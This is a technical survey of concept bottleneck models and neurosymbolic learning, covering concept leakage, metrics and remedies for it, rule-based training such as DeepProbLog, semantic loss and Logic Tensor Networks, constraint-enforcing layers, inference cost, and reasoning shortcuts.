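A learned rule refers to concepts that are present or absent, but most concept bottleneck models pass graded scores to their output stage. Suppose a model has to tell zebras from tigers using only the concept "striped", and it gives zebras a score of 0.62 and tigers a score of 0.58. Both scores mean "probably striped", which is correct, so the concept's measured accuracy is 100%. Yet an output stage that answers "zebra" whenever the score is above 0.60 never makes a mistake, because the small gap between the scores identifies the animal even though having stripes can't.

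This is *leakage*, in which concept scores carry information about the output beyond what the concepts mean. Leakage makes printed rules misleading. If the rule given for a zebra is "zebra ← striped", it would also classify every tiger as a zebra, so it can't be how the model decides. Correcting a score can also cause an error. If someone raises a tiger's "striped" score from 0.58 to 1, because the animal is plainly striped, the answer changes from "tiger" to "zebra".

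### Where leakage comes from

Joint training directly rewards leakage. When a concept is present, the usual penalty is the negative logarithm of its score. If the model scores a shared concept 0.99 for zebras and 0.97 for tigers, the penalties are only 0.01 and 0.03, and the difference in scores can be used to tell the animals apart. Guessing between them would give an output loss of 0.69. With equal weights, leakage therefore lowers the total loss, and a smaller weight λ on the concept penalty lowers it further.

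The one-concept knee X-ray models in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* show how much information a single concept score can carry. Depending on the concept, joint models had an error of 0.44 to 0.50, while a predictor given the concept's true value had an error of 0.59 to 0.80. The joint models did nearly as well with one concept as with all ten, which gave an error of 0.42. Sequential models were much closer to the predictor given true values, with an error of 0.56 to 0.76.

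This suggested that training the concept stage separately would prevent leakage, but Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues found that it does not (*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, 2021). They took images of handwritten digits, removed every 4 and 5, and trained a concept stage on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both concepts are false for every remaining image, so their true values don't help tell odd digits from even ones. Yet a second network, trained afterwards on the concept stage's scores for the two concepts, told odd from even with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

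This happens because a score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4". A 9 might lie closer to that boundary than a 0 and so get a slightly higher score, even if both scores are close to zero. The scores therefore work as rough coordinates, and a few of them can locate an image quite well.

The concepts don't even have to mean anything. Mahinpei and colleagues drew random flat boundaries through the space of pixel values and treated each as a concept that is true on one side. They then predicted whether a digit was odd or even, using only images of 0, 1, 6 and 7:

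| Random concepts | Accuracy from true/false values | Accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A network given the pixels reached 99% accuracy. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a set of concepts is relevant, especially if the set is large.

Leakage gets worse when the concepts leave out something that the output depends on. In another experiment, the data came from three independent numbers, and the model had to decide whether at least two were positive. It had concepts for the signs of the first two only. If those signs differ, the answer depends on the third number and the model can only guess, so the true concepts allow 75% accuracy. Jointly trained models exceeded 90% unless λ was large. Each concept's score also carried information about the third number. Mahinpei and colleagues tried adding a spare node for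 the missing concept, but the node did not reliably represent it.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment using concepts that describe a local biopsy, such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts covers. If the score for tumour grade also encodes signs of spread, a doctor who corrects the grade changes that hidden information too.

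They identify an output stage that is too simple for the task as another cause that matters for rules. Suppose the right answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. A linear layer can't compute this from the true concept values, so training may distort the concept scores until it can. In seven of nine comparisons, models with a linear output stage leaked more when the task was not linear. Using a simple output stage to make the final step readable can therefore make the concepts harder to interpret.

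### Concepts read from the wrong part of the image

A concept predictor can also get the right answer from the wrong evidence. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* used heat maps to find the pixels that most affected the prediction of "wing pattern". These pixels covered the whole bird, even in an independently trained model. Heat maps are uncertain evidence, and the paper raises doubts about them. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) tested the problem more directly by changing the images. In that paper, a predictor respects *locality* if it depends only on the part of the input that determines the concept.

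Raman and colleagues covered parts of bird photographs with black patches. Hiding the relevant part changed a concept's score by 0.113 on average, and hiding an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. The gap was larger in photographs of everyday objects (0.144 against 0.095). In one bird photograph, the model still predicted the tail's colour with the tail covered, which the researchers attribute to its use of the head and body. The labels encourage this because all birds of a species have the same concept labels, so a network that recognises the species can infer the tail's colour.

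A concept's score can depend on pixels outside the concept's area even when concepts are uncorrelated. Raman and colleagues also made drawings in which the shape at each position was independent of the others. Seven-layer predictors identified every shape correctly, but the worst possible change to pixels outside a shape's area could move its score by more than 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Such changes produce unnatural images, so the bird result is better evidence about ordinary use. Training on more varied combinations of concepts made the scores more stable on natural inputs.

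A locality failure can occur without leakage, since a tail colour inferred from the head may carry no extra information about the species. But it still limits where a rule works, just as a driving network that relied on brake lights would fail on empty streets.

### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage by comparing a concept's score with its true value. They use *mutual information*, I(a, b), which is how much knowing a reduces uncertainty about b, and *entropy*, H(y), which is the total uncertainty about the output y. For a concept with true value cᵢ and score ĉᵢ, the *concepts-task leakage* is

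CTLᵢ = max(0, (I(ĉᵢ, y) − I(cᵢ, y)) / H(y))

With equal numbers of zebras and tigers, the true value of "striped" gives no information about which animal it is, but the score fully determines it, so the leakage is 1. *Interconcept leakage* applies the same comparison to the information that pairs of concepts give about each other.

Ordinary accuracy can fail to reveal leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on synthetic images of coloured shapes, with λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.01. Both had perfect accuracy on concepts and outputs. When the researchers replaced the concept scores with the true values, the first model stayed perfect, but the second model's accuracy fell by 67 percentage points. The leakage measures distinguished the two models without this test. Across eight datasets, the correlation between concepts-task leakage and such losses in accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

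A low leakage score doesn't show that a model uses its concepts to predict the output. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a concepts-task leakage of 0.052 for an ordinary bottleneck, 0.098 for concept embeddings and 0.002 for an energy-based model. The energy-based model predicts the output from the image instead of from its concepts, so extra information in the concepts wouldn't improve its predictions. Leakage estimates also depend on the tools used to compute them. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) tested a related measure mainly on synthetic data and found that its stability varied with the classifier used.

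### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1 before passing it to the output stage. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), models with graded scores were highly accurate on artificial data whose concepts carried no information about the output. Rounding brought accuracy down to about 50%, as expected with uninformative concepts. Rounding is less effective with many concepts, since 100 meaningless true/false values still gave 78% accuracy on the digits. It also lowers accuracy when concepts are missing. After Parisini and colleagues removed a large share of the concepts from a bird dataset and a skin-lesion dataset, the best accuracy they could get from the true values of the remaining concepts fell from about 100% to 84% on both.

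*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) changes the training instead. Ordinary training requires a concept's representation to reveal the concept, but not to exclude other information. The paper's *minimal* models add a penalty for the squared distance between the representation and a fixed target, which is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. Zebras and tigers are both striped, so the penalty pulls their representations of "striped" towards 3, and added random noise blurs any small remaining difference. If this works perfectly, the model can be no more accurate than its concepts allow, so it too loses accuracy when the set of concepts is incomplete.

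Another approach sends the missing information through a *side channel* and limits how much the model uses it. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, include rule-based systems in this group. In the Memory Reasoner, the side channel is the choice of rule, and in the Deep Concept Reasoner, it is the polarities and relevances that make up the rule. To measure dependence on the channel, they run the model once normally and once with a channel value that does not depend on the input. The *Sidechannel Independence Score* is the share of inputs that get the same output both times.

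Models trained only for accuracy had low scores, sometimes even when the concepts were sufficient for the task. Debot and Marra then penalised differences between the two runs. On photographs of celebrities, this reduced the accuracy of a model with a linear output stage from 84.94% to 84.75%, and its largest weights shifted from unnamed numbers to concepts such as "grey hair". When the task was adding handwritten digits, models with simple output stages could be accurate or independent of the side channel, but not both. The Memory Reasoner had the same problem until Debot and Marra changed how it learns rules, which made it close to perfect in both accuracy and independence.

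*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) limits the side channel by randomly switching off parts of it during training. Accuracy stayed nearly the same with up to 55% of the concepts removed, much as the Memory Reasoner's did on faces, so accuracy is again a poor measure of how much the concepts contribute.

A more complete set of concepts removes the main reason for leakage without reducing accuracy, but someone has to define and label the extra concepts. Parisini and colleagues recommend first training flexible classifiers on the true concept values. They conclude that the task does not suit a concept-based model if none of these classifiers is accurate enough and no more labels are available.

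### The case for allowing some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that this standard would rule out most real tasks, because real concept sets are rarely complete. On this view, leakage is benign if it supplies information the concepts lack and stays separate from the part of the representation that people change when they correct a concept.

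The main experiment used bird photographs with only 22 concepts. A model with little leakage identified 47.6% of the birds. A hybrid model, which also had 500 unnamed activations, identified 73.3% and predicted the concepts about as well as the first model. During training, the hybrid also had to predict the species with the true concept values inserted, which encouraged its output stage to use them. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five inputs with the largest weights in the two models. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, about as many as when two training runs of the low-leakage model were compared. Without the extra prediction task, the average was only 2.0.

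These results refute the claim that leakage always stops a model from using its concepts, but they don't show that the concepts explain its decisions. The hybrid's advantage of 26 percentage points depends on information outside the 22 concepts, so no rule over those concepts can account for it, and the five largest weights are a poor guide to the combined effect of 500 others. Debot and Marra likewise point out that a model can respond well to corrections while relying heavily on its side channel.

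Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either if its concepts are incomplete. Incomplete concepts indeed can't fully explain why a bird belongs to its species. But the non-leaky model's decision still follows from its concepts, even when it is wrong, which is what someone needs to check or edit the rule. A user who mainly wants correct answers and a partial explanation has good reason to prefer the hybrid.

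### Concept labels from vision-language models

Labelling is the main obstacle to larger concept sets, so many researchers now get labels from vision-language models, which are trained on images together with text. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compared such labels with the reference annotations for three datasets. The table gives the labels' precision, then their recall, both averaged over the two possible values of each concept.

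| Labelling model | Synthetic shapes | Celebrity faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32% / 30% | 58% / 65% | 53% / 58% |
| Grounding DINO | 18% / 64% | 56% / 54% | 97% / 90% |
| LLaVA | 13% / 13% | 69% / 67% | 92% / 66% |

The poor results on simple coloured shapes are surprising. Debole and colleagues suspect the artificial images differed too much from the models' training data. They chose models cheap enough to label whole datasets and expect larger ones to do better, so these figures are a poor guide to what the strongest models of 2026 could achieve.

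Bad labels often did little harm to the outputs, so a developer who checked only the outputs could have missed the problem. On the shapes, a "label-free" bottleneck that learned from CLIP scored 0.96 out of 1 for its outputs but 0.31 for its concepts, while a bottleneck with the reference labels scored 0.99 for both. On the faces, where the task was to predict a celebrity's sex, every machine-labelled model scored at least 0.95 for outputs and none scored above 0.51 for concepts.

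Leakage varied more than would be expected from label quality alone. Debole and colleagues measured it by comparing how well the least relevant concepts predicted the output with how well those concepts' true values did. On a scale from 0 to 1, models trained on machine labels scored between 0.42 and 0.99 on the faces, against 0.41 with the reference labels. On the birds they scored 0.02 or less, against 0.10 with the reference labels.

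Developers of these systems usually let a language model propose the concepts as well, sometimes up to ten thousand. When Debole and colleagues restricted the systems to the 112 standard bird concepts, accuracy fell below the originally published figures, even though those concepts are enough to identify the species. They suggest that a longer list lets more information through even if its concepts mean nothing, as the random concepts did for the handwritten digits.

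## Training concepts through rules given in advance

If people already know the rule that connects concepts to an output, they can often train a network to detect the concepts without labelling them. The rule and the correct output together narrow down which concepts can be present in an input, and the network learns from this constraint.

### Learning digits from their sums

*DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) is a programming language for logical rules with probabilities, some of which come from neural networks. The researchers used it to train a network on pairs of pictures of handwritten digits, labelled only with the sum of the two digits. The network gives each picture a probability for every digit from 0 to 9, and the program contains the rule that the output is the sum of the two digits.

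There are 100 possible pairs of digits. If the label is 3, only four of them fit: 0 and 3, 1 and 2, 2 and 1, and 3 and 0. The label doesn't settle which of these the pictures show, so DeepProbLog adds up the probabilities of all four. In general, for an input x, an output y and an assignment c of values to the concepts, it computes

p(y | x) = ∑ p(c | x), summed over every c for which the rule yields y

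This is called *weighted model counting*, where a "model" is an assignment that satisfies a formula and its weight is its probability. DeepProbLog computes p(c | x) by multiplying the probabilities of the individual concepts, which assumes they are independent given the input.

Suppose that for the first picture the network gives the digit 1 a probability of 0.4, and 0, 2 and 3 a probability of 0.1 each. For the second picture, it gives 2 a probability of 0.5, and 0, 1 and 3 a probability of 0.1 each. The rest is spread over larger digits. Then

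p(3 | x) = 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.23

Training adjusts the network's weights to raise this number. A small increase in the probability that the first picture shows a 1 raises it by 0.5 times as much, because 0.5 is the probability that the second picture shows a 2. The same increase for 0, 2 or 3 raises it by only 0.1 times as much, and an increase for 7 has no effect, because no digit added to 7 makes 3. Backpropagation carries these rates of change, called *gradients*, from the digit probabilities back to the weights, much as if someone had labelled the first picture "probably a 1".

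An untrained network gives all digits similar probabilities, so at first a label of 3 doesn't favour any of the four pairs that add up to 3. But a sum of 0 is only possible with two 0s, and a sum of 18 only with two 9s. Once the network recognises 0s, it can learn 1s from pairs that add up to 1, because the same network reads both pictures. It can then learn the other digits in a similar way. Addition is unusually helpful in this respect, and other rules leave more room for reasoning shortcuts.

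DeepProbLog learned faster and became more accurate than an ordinary network that sorted pairs of pictures of digits directly into the 19 possible sums. With a small change to the program, it could also add three-digit numbers after training only on single digits. Manhaeve and colleagues checked the learned concepts themselves in another task, a game with a coin and coloured balls. After training on 256 games labelled only as won or lost, the networks classified both the coins and the colours correctly.

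Valentin, Genevès and colleagues (2026) ran a less artificial test in *DPNL*, using 330 training photographs of leaves from 11 plant species. A fixed decision tree derived the species from the leaf's margin, shape and texture, and the network had to learn these three features from the species labels alone. Their system correctly identified 80.8% of the test leaves, compared with 43.3% for DeepProbLog. Both systems compute the same sum exactly, so the gap presumably comes from how the networks were trained. These accuracies are for species, so they don't show whether the feature called "margin" describes the leaf's margin.

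### Probabilities and truth degrees

The same count works for the driving rule. If the probability of a red light is 0.7 and that of a pedestrian is 0.2, three assignments make the car stop: a red light alone, a pedestrian alone, or both. Their probabilities give

p(stop) = 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.56 + 0.06 + 0.14 = 0.76

The fuzzy values are 0.7 in Gödel logic (the maximum) and 0.9 in Łukasiewicz logic (the capped sum). The capped sum is higher than the probability because it double-counts the 0.14 chance that both are true.

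This choice affects what the network learns. If the car should have stopped, training on the probability raises both concepts, with gradients of 0.8 for "red light" and 0.3 for "pedestrian". With the maximum, only "red light" gets a gradient, so the network learns nothing about pedestrians from this image. With the capped sum, both concepts get a gradient of 1 until the sum reaches 1, and then neither gets any. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) describe corresponding differences for "and". For example, Gödel's version sends a gradient only to the smallest value.

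A third fuzzy "or", a + b − ab, also gives 0.76 here, but whether it matches the probability depends on how the rule is written. "Red light or red light" means the same as "red light", so its probability is still 0.7, yet this formula gives 0.7 + 0.7 − 0.49 = 0.91. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017) ran into this problem in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* when they tried fuzzy logic on the rule that exactly one class is correct. One reasonable way of writing the rule always had the value 1, and another was nearly always within 0.01 of 1, so neither gave the network anything useful to learn from.

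Both kinds of system fit De Smet and De Raedt's definition, which combines a logic with a belief. In DeepProbLog, the logic's value is 0 or 1 and the belief is a probability. A purely fuzzy system assigns all belief to a single set of truth degrees, so the result is the formula's fuzzy value for those degrees.

*A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf, 2026) points out that one can also keep the formula and change the arithmetic. If minimum replaces multiplication and maximum replaces addition in the calculation above, the three terms become 0.7, 0.2 and 0.2, and the result is the Gödel value of 0.7. If only addition is replaced by maximum, the result is 0.56, the probability of the most likely single reason for stopping. De Smet and De Raedt's definition covers inference but does not specify how a system learns, and systems with the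 same underlying count can treat violations of a rule very differently.

### Rules as penalties

A rule can also say which outputs are allowed together. Xu and colleagues' *semantic loss* measures how far a network is from satisfying such a rule α:

semantic loss = −log ∑ p(c | x), summed over every c that satisfies α

The sum is again a weighted model count, here equal to the probability that the rule holds. Training minimises the ordinary error plus a chosen weight times this loss.

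Suppose a traffic light must be exactly one of red, amber and green, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The probability that exactly one is on is

0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.58

so the loss is about 0.54. It falls to 0 if the network gives red a probability of 1 and the others 0. It also falls to 0 if the network is certain that a red light is amber. The rule only pushes the network towards a definite answer, and labelled examples have to supply the meaning.

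With 100 labelled handwritten digits and many unlabelled ones, semantic loss raised accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%. On pictures of clothing, it raised accuracy from 69.5% to 86.7%. When every training image had a label, the loss made practically no difference, because the networks already satisfied the rule on almost all of those images.

Xu and colleagues also tried rules that are much harder to satisfy. In one task, a network had to mark the edges of the shortest route through a small grid, and the rule required the marked edges to form a valid route. Without the semantic loss, the network got 86% of individual edges right, but only 7% of its outputs were valid routes. Adding the loss raised that share to 70%. In a task about ranking types of sushi, it raised the share of valid rankings from 3% to 55%. These gains are large, but nothing prevents the trained network from breaking the rule.

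*Logic Tensor Networks* are a fuzzy method for training with first-order rules. Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020), in *Logic Tensor Networks*, let a neural network compute the truth degree of each property, such as "x is a pedestrian". Their preferred operators are

not a = 1 − a
a and b = ab
a or b = a + b − ab
if a then b = 1 − a + ab

"For every x" combines the truth degrees u₁, …, uₙ of all the examples:

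1 − ((1/n) ∑(1 − uᵢ)^p)^(1/p)

The constant p determines how much exceptions lower a rule's overall truth degree. If a rule has truth degrees of 1, 0.9 and 0.4 on three images, its overall truth degree is 0.77 with p = 1 and 0.65 with p = 2, and it approaches the minimum, 0.4, as p grows. A low p therefore suits rules of thumb, and a high p suits rules that should have no exceptions.

Ordinary labels are also written as formulas. The knowledge base can include "image 1 is a nine" or, when the digit is uncertain, the weaker "image 1 is an eight or a nine". Some of the operators can stop the network from learning when truth degrees are at their extremes. For instance, if a and b are both 0, changing either one alone leaves the product ab at 0, so training gets no gradient from it. Badreddine and colleagues avoid this by moving truth degrees slightly away from 0 and 1 where needed.

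Training adjusts the networks so that the formulas become as true as possible. The first paper on the method, also called *Logic Tensor Networks* (2016), defined learning as approximate satisfiability, and *NeuPSL* (2022) describes the method as relaxing first-order constraints into a loss function. The rules are therefore soft constraints, as with semantic loss. A recent paper, *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026), applies the method to processes such as handling loan applications.

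A soft rule can also pull a concept in the wrong direction. Suppose the rule is "if there is a pedestrian, stop", and for some image the truth degree of "pedestrian" is 0.8 and that of "stop" is 0.3. The rule's truth degree is 1 − 0.8 + 0.24 = 0.44. Increasing "stop" raises it at a rate of 0.8, and decreasing "pedestrian" raises it at a rate of 0.7. Training therefore pushes the network almost as strongly to miss the pedestrian as to stop the car. Takemura and Inoue point out that a network can satisfy an "if" rule completely by never detecting its condition.

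### Layers that rule out violations

Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, replaced a network's last layer with one that cannot break the rule. It computes the probability of a complete output y as

p(y | x) = q(y | x) · c(x, y) / Z(x)

Here q is the network's own estimate, and c is 1 if the output satisfies the rule and 0 otherwise. Z is the sum of q · c over all possible outputs, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1 again.

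For the driving rule, let the network predict "red light", "pedestrian" and "stop" separately, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.6. Four of the eight combinations satisfy "stop if and only if red light or pedestrian":

| Red light | Pedestrian | Decision | Network's estimate | After the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Stop | 0.336 | 0.61 |
| Yes | Yes | Stop | 0.084 | 0.15 |
| No | Yes | Stop | 0.036 | 0.07 |
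| No | No | Go | 0.096 | 0.17 |

The estimates add up to Z = 0.552, and the other four combinations, such as "red light, go", now have a probability of zero. For independent estimates like these, semantic loss is −log Z. It pushes the network to increase Z during training, while the layer divides by Z on every input, including new ones.

Ahmed and colleagues compared the two approaches on the route and ranking tasks and on finding the cheapest path across 12 × 12 maps from the computer game Warcraft II. The first figure in each cell is the percentage of outputs that were entirely correct, and the second is the percentage that satisfied the rule:

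| Method | Routes | Rankings | Warcraft maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 5.6 / 7.0 | 1.0 / 2.7 | 55.0 / 56.9 |
| With semantic loss | 28.5 / 75.2 | 15.0 / 69.8 | 59.4 / 61.2 |
| With probabilistic layer | 37.6 / 100 | 20.8 / 100 | 78.2 / 100 |

Their version of semantic loss satisfied the rules somewhat more often than Xu and colleagues' version did. DeepProbLog's rules are also hard constraints, in the sense that its program derives every output from the concepts.

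#### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee is only that the predicted symbols obey the rules, and they can still be wrong. On one genetic dataset, predictions from Ahmed and colleagues' layer always obeyed the category hierarchy, but the layer predicted every label correctly for only 3.8% of the examples.

Two systems can follow the same rule and reach opposite decisions. Suppose a car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian, and the concepts "red light" and "pedestrian" each have a probability of 0.4. Weighted model counting gives "stop" a probability of 0.64, so the car stops, although neither concept is more likely than not. A system that outputs the most likely complete combination picks "no red light, no pedestrian, go", which has a probability of 0.36. This output also satisfies the rule, but the car drives on when it should probably stop.

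*CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) introduces a newer layer that has a similar problem. The layer sets the output variables one at a time, in an order chosen by the user. It keeps the network's most probable value for each variable if the rules and the values already set allow it. Otherwise, it shifts just enough probability to make the most likely permitted value win. Suppose the light is red, and the network gives "red light" a probability of 0.7, "pedestrian" 0.2 and "stop" 0.4. If the concepts come first, the layer keeps "red light" and changes the decision to "stop". If the decision comes first, the layer keeps "go" and then has to change "red light" to absent. Both results obey the rule that the car must stop at a red light, but in the second case the car drives through the light and the explanation wrongly reports that there was no red light.

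Konathala and colleagues also tested whether training with their layer teaches the network the rule. On the 12 × 12 Warcraft maps, a plain network found the lowest-weight path in 59.7% of cases, and a network with the layer found it in 78.7%. The rate was 57.8% when they trained with the layer and then removed it, and 78.3% when they added it only after training. Nearly all of the benefit came from correcting the outputs, so enforcing the rule in this way did not lead the network to learn it.

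### The cost of counting

Adding two N-digit numbers involves 10^(2N) possible combinations of digits, or 100 million for four-digit numbers. Checking one combination is easy, but a system that checks them one by one soon becomes too slow as N grows. The general problem is *#P-hard*, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check. No known algorithm solves such problems in polynomial time, which is time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

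Particular rules can still be easy. A standard method is to compile the rule into a *circuit*, a diagram of "and" and "or" steps in which a computer can replace "and" with multiplication and "or" with addition. This isn't possible with "red light ∨ pedestrian" as it stands, because adding 0.7 and 0.2 counts the overlap twice. The equivalent formula

red light ∨ (¬red light ∧ pedestrian)

works, because its two alternatives can never both be true. It gives 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76. The parts of each "and" must also have no concepts in common, so that multiplying their probabilities is correct. One pass up the circuit then gives the probability and one pass down gives all the gradients, in time proportional to the circuit's size. The difficulty doesn't disappear, however, since some rules only have enormous circuits.

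The way a rule is written also affects how much computation it requires. According to *Π-NeSy* (2025), Logic Tensor Networks and the NeuPSL system list all possible sums, so their computation grows exponentially with the number of digits. A program that adds column by column and carries, as people do, has far fewer possibilities to count. Konathala and colleagues report that DeepSoftLog, which uses a hand-designed procedure of this kind, kept exact inference and got 28.0% of sums of two 100-digit numbers right, against 13.8% for their own layer. The procedure doesn't directly apply to adding a long list of single digits, where DeepSoftLog ran out of time beyond 16 digits.

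#### Searching only where necessary

Valentin and colleagues avoid building the whole circuit by assigning values to the concepts one at a time and checking after each step whether the output is already settled. In the driving example, the system might start with "red light". If there is one, the car stops whatever else is true, so p(stop) is at least 0.7. If there isn't, the system moves on to "pedestrian". No pedestrian means "go", which lowers the upper limit from 1 to 0.76. The last case, a pedestrian without a red light, raises the lower limit to 0.76 as well. A user can stop the search at any point and still have correct limits on the exact probability.

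Other approximations have no such limits. Scallop keeps only the k most probable ways of deriving an output. With k = 1, it would keep only the pair 1 and 2 in the earlier sum and compute 0.20 instead of 0.23. The pairs it drops get no gradient, which is risky early in training, when the network's favourite pair may well be wrong. A-NeSI trains a second neural network to predict the result of the count. Valentin and colleagues compared these systems on adding two N-digit numbers, with only the sums as labels:

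| System | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 4 | N = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, exact | 91.0% | out of time | out of time | out of time |
| DPNL, exact | 91.0% | 87.4% | 83.2% | out of time |
| DPNL, stopped early | 91.2% | 86.4% | 82.7% | 72.3% |
| Scallop, top k | 82.6% | 75.2% | out of time | out of time |
| A-NeSI, "explain" version | 89.5% | 77.1% | 65.8% | 70.2% |

At N = 4, exact DPNL needed about six seconds of reasoning per training example. Stopping early cut this to about a quarter of a second, and A-NeSI took 0.03 seconds. The accuracy comparison is somewhat unfair to A-NeSI, which has reached 92.6% at N = 4 with longer training. A-NeSI did better at N = 8 than at N = 4 because all the systems trained for longer there. DPNL's accuracy at N = 8 varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points.

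#### A thousand digits

Systems can be tested on much longer problems when the task is adding up a list of single digits. *CTSketch* (2025) tested lists of 4 to 1,024 digits. Scallop's accuracy fell from 88.9% on 4 digits to 8.4% on 16, and it ran out of time on 64. IndeCateR, which estimates gradients by sampling, got 44.4% of the 64-digit sums right but less than 1% of the 256-digit sums. Konathala and colleagues ran both their own layer and the CTSketch system, which stores a compressed approximation of the program's results, on lists of 1,024 digits. Each took about four minutes per pass through the training data.

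A system that can run at this size may still be inaccurate. Even with perfect reasoning afterwards, a network that reads single digits with 99.5% accuracy would read all 1,024 correctly only about 0.6% of the time.

Konathala and colleagues' layer scales because it needs to find only one permitted output, not count them all, and because it does most of the logical computation in advance by compiling the rules. The computation needed for compiling still grows exponentially, but only with the number of earlier variables that can affect a single later one. On 30 × 30 Warcraft maps, every path the layer produced was valid, although only 12.1% had the lowest total weight. The other methods that guarantee valid paths ran out of time, and the methods without guarantees produced valid paths less than 7% of the time.

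They allowed five seconds per training example, and within that limit Ahmed and colleagues' layer failed even on the 12 × 12 maps it had handled in 2022. The way the path rule was written for this test may have contributed, so the "out of time" result reflects the particular set-up as much as the method. The arithmetic models were also trained with full supervision instead of from the sums alone, so the thousand-digit result shows that a layer can enforce a rule at that size, but not that a network can learn unlabelled concepts from the rule.

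## When the output is right but the concepts are wrong

Training concepts through a rule works only if the rule and the output labels allow only one meaning for each concept. The driving rule allows many, so a network can apply "red light" to pedestrians too. More images of the same kind don't remove this reasoning shortcut, because it already gives the correct output on all of them.

### Counting the possible meanings

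*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* shows how to count shortcuts. Let g be the true combination of concepts in an image, and β(g) the output that the rule derives from it. A map α gives, for every true combination g, the combination α(g) that the network predicts. All the network's outputs are correct if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data

If α leaves every combination unchanged, the concepts are right. Any other map that meets the condition is a reasoning shortcut. The count assumes that the image determines the true concepts and that the concepts determine the output.

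In the driving example, two yes/no concepts make four combinations:

| What the image shows | Correct decision | Predictions that give this decision |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Go | Neither |
| Red light only | Stop | Red light only, pedestrian only, or both |
| Pedestrian only | Stop | Red light only, pedestrian only, or both |
| Both | Stop | Red light only, pedestrian only, or both |

The first row allows one prediction and each of the others allows three, so 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 maps always give the correct decision. One is the intended map and the other 26 are shortcuts. For example, one shortcut predicts "red light only" in all three stopping rows, and another swaps the two concepts.

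In general, each group of M combinations that lead to the same output multiplies the number of maps by M^M. For the sum of two digits, this gives about 5 × 10^78 maps if the network can process the two pictures jointly in any way. If it must apply the same digit classifier to each picture separately, and the data include every pair, only the correct map is left.

These counts cover networks that make one prediction for each combination, but a network can also divide its probability among several predictions. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* proves that in probabilistic systems such as DeepProbLog, every optimal solution of this second kind is a mixture of the maps counted above. So if there are no shortcuts among those maps, there are no mixed shortcuts either.

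### What happens when the rule changes

All 26 shortcuts work equally well for the original task, but not for the ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency. With 15 of the shortcuts, the ambulance would fail to stop for a pedestrian in at least one of the four situations, because the network would output "red light only". Another 8 would only make it stop unnecessarily at red lights, and the remaining 3 would cause no mistakes.

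The same problem affects systems that learn by acting. Marconato and colleagues describe a simulated agent that has to reach a pickaxe and a gem, in either order, before going to a door. The agent can swap the concepts "pickaxe" and "gem" without losing any reward. If someone then gives it a task that requires only the gem, it will go to the pickaxe.

### Four causes

According to *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, the number of shortcuts depends on the rules, the training data, the loss and the network's architecture. Changing each of these in the driving example gives the following counts:

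| Change | Maps with correct outputs | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 26 |
| Rules: a second output equal to "red light" | 4 | 3 |
| Data: no pedestrians without a red light | 36 | 35 |
| Loss: concept labels for "pedestrian only" images | 9 | 8 |
| Loss: different combinations need different predictions | 6 | 5 |
| Architecture: each concept predicted from its own part of the scene | 1 | 0 |

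With the second output, the network also has to predict "red light" correctly, so it can get only the pedestrian concept wrong, and only when the light is red. Two of the three remaining shortcuts would still make the ambulance miss a pedestrian at a red light.

The condition on α applies only to combinations that occur in training. If no image shows a pedestrian without a red light, the network can predict anything for that combination, including "neither", and the count rises to 1 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 36.

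The architecture has the largest effect in this example. If the "red light" prediction can depend only on the traffic light and the "pedestrian" prediction only on people, a mistake in either one leads to a wrong decision in some cases. But this protection depends on the data. If pedestrians appear only at red lights, a network that never detects pedestrians still makes the right decision on every training example.

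### Symmetries in the rules

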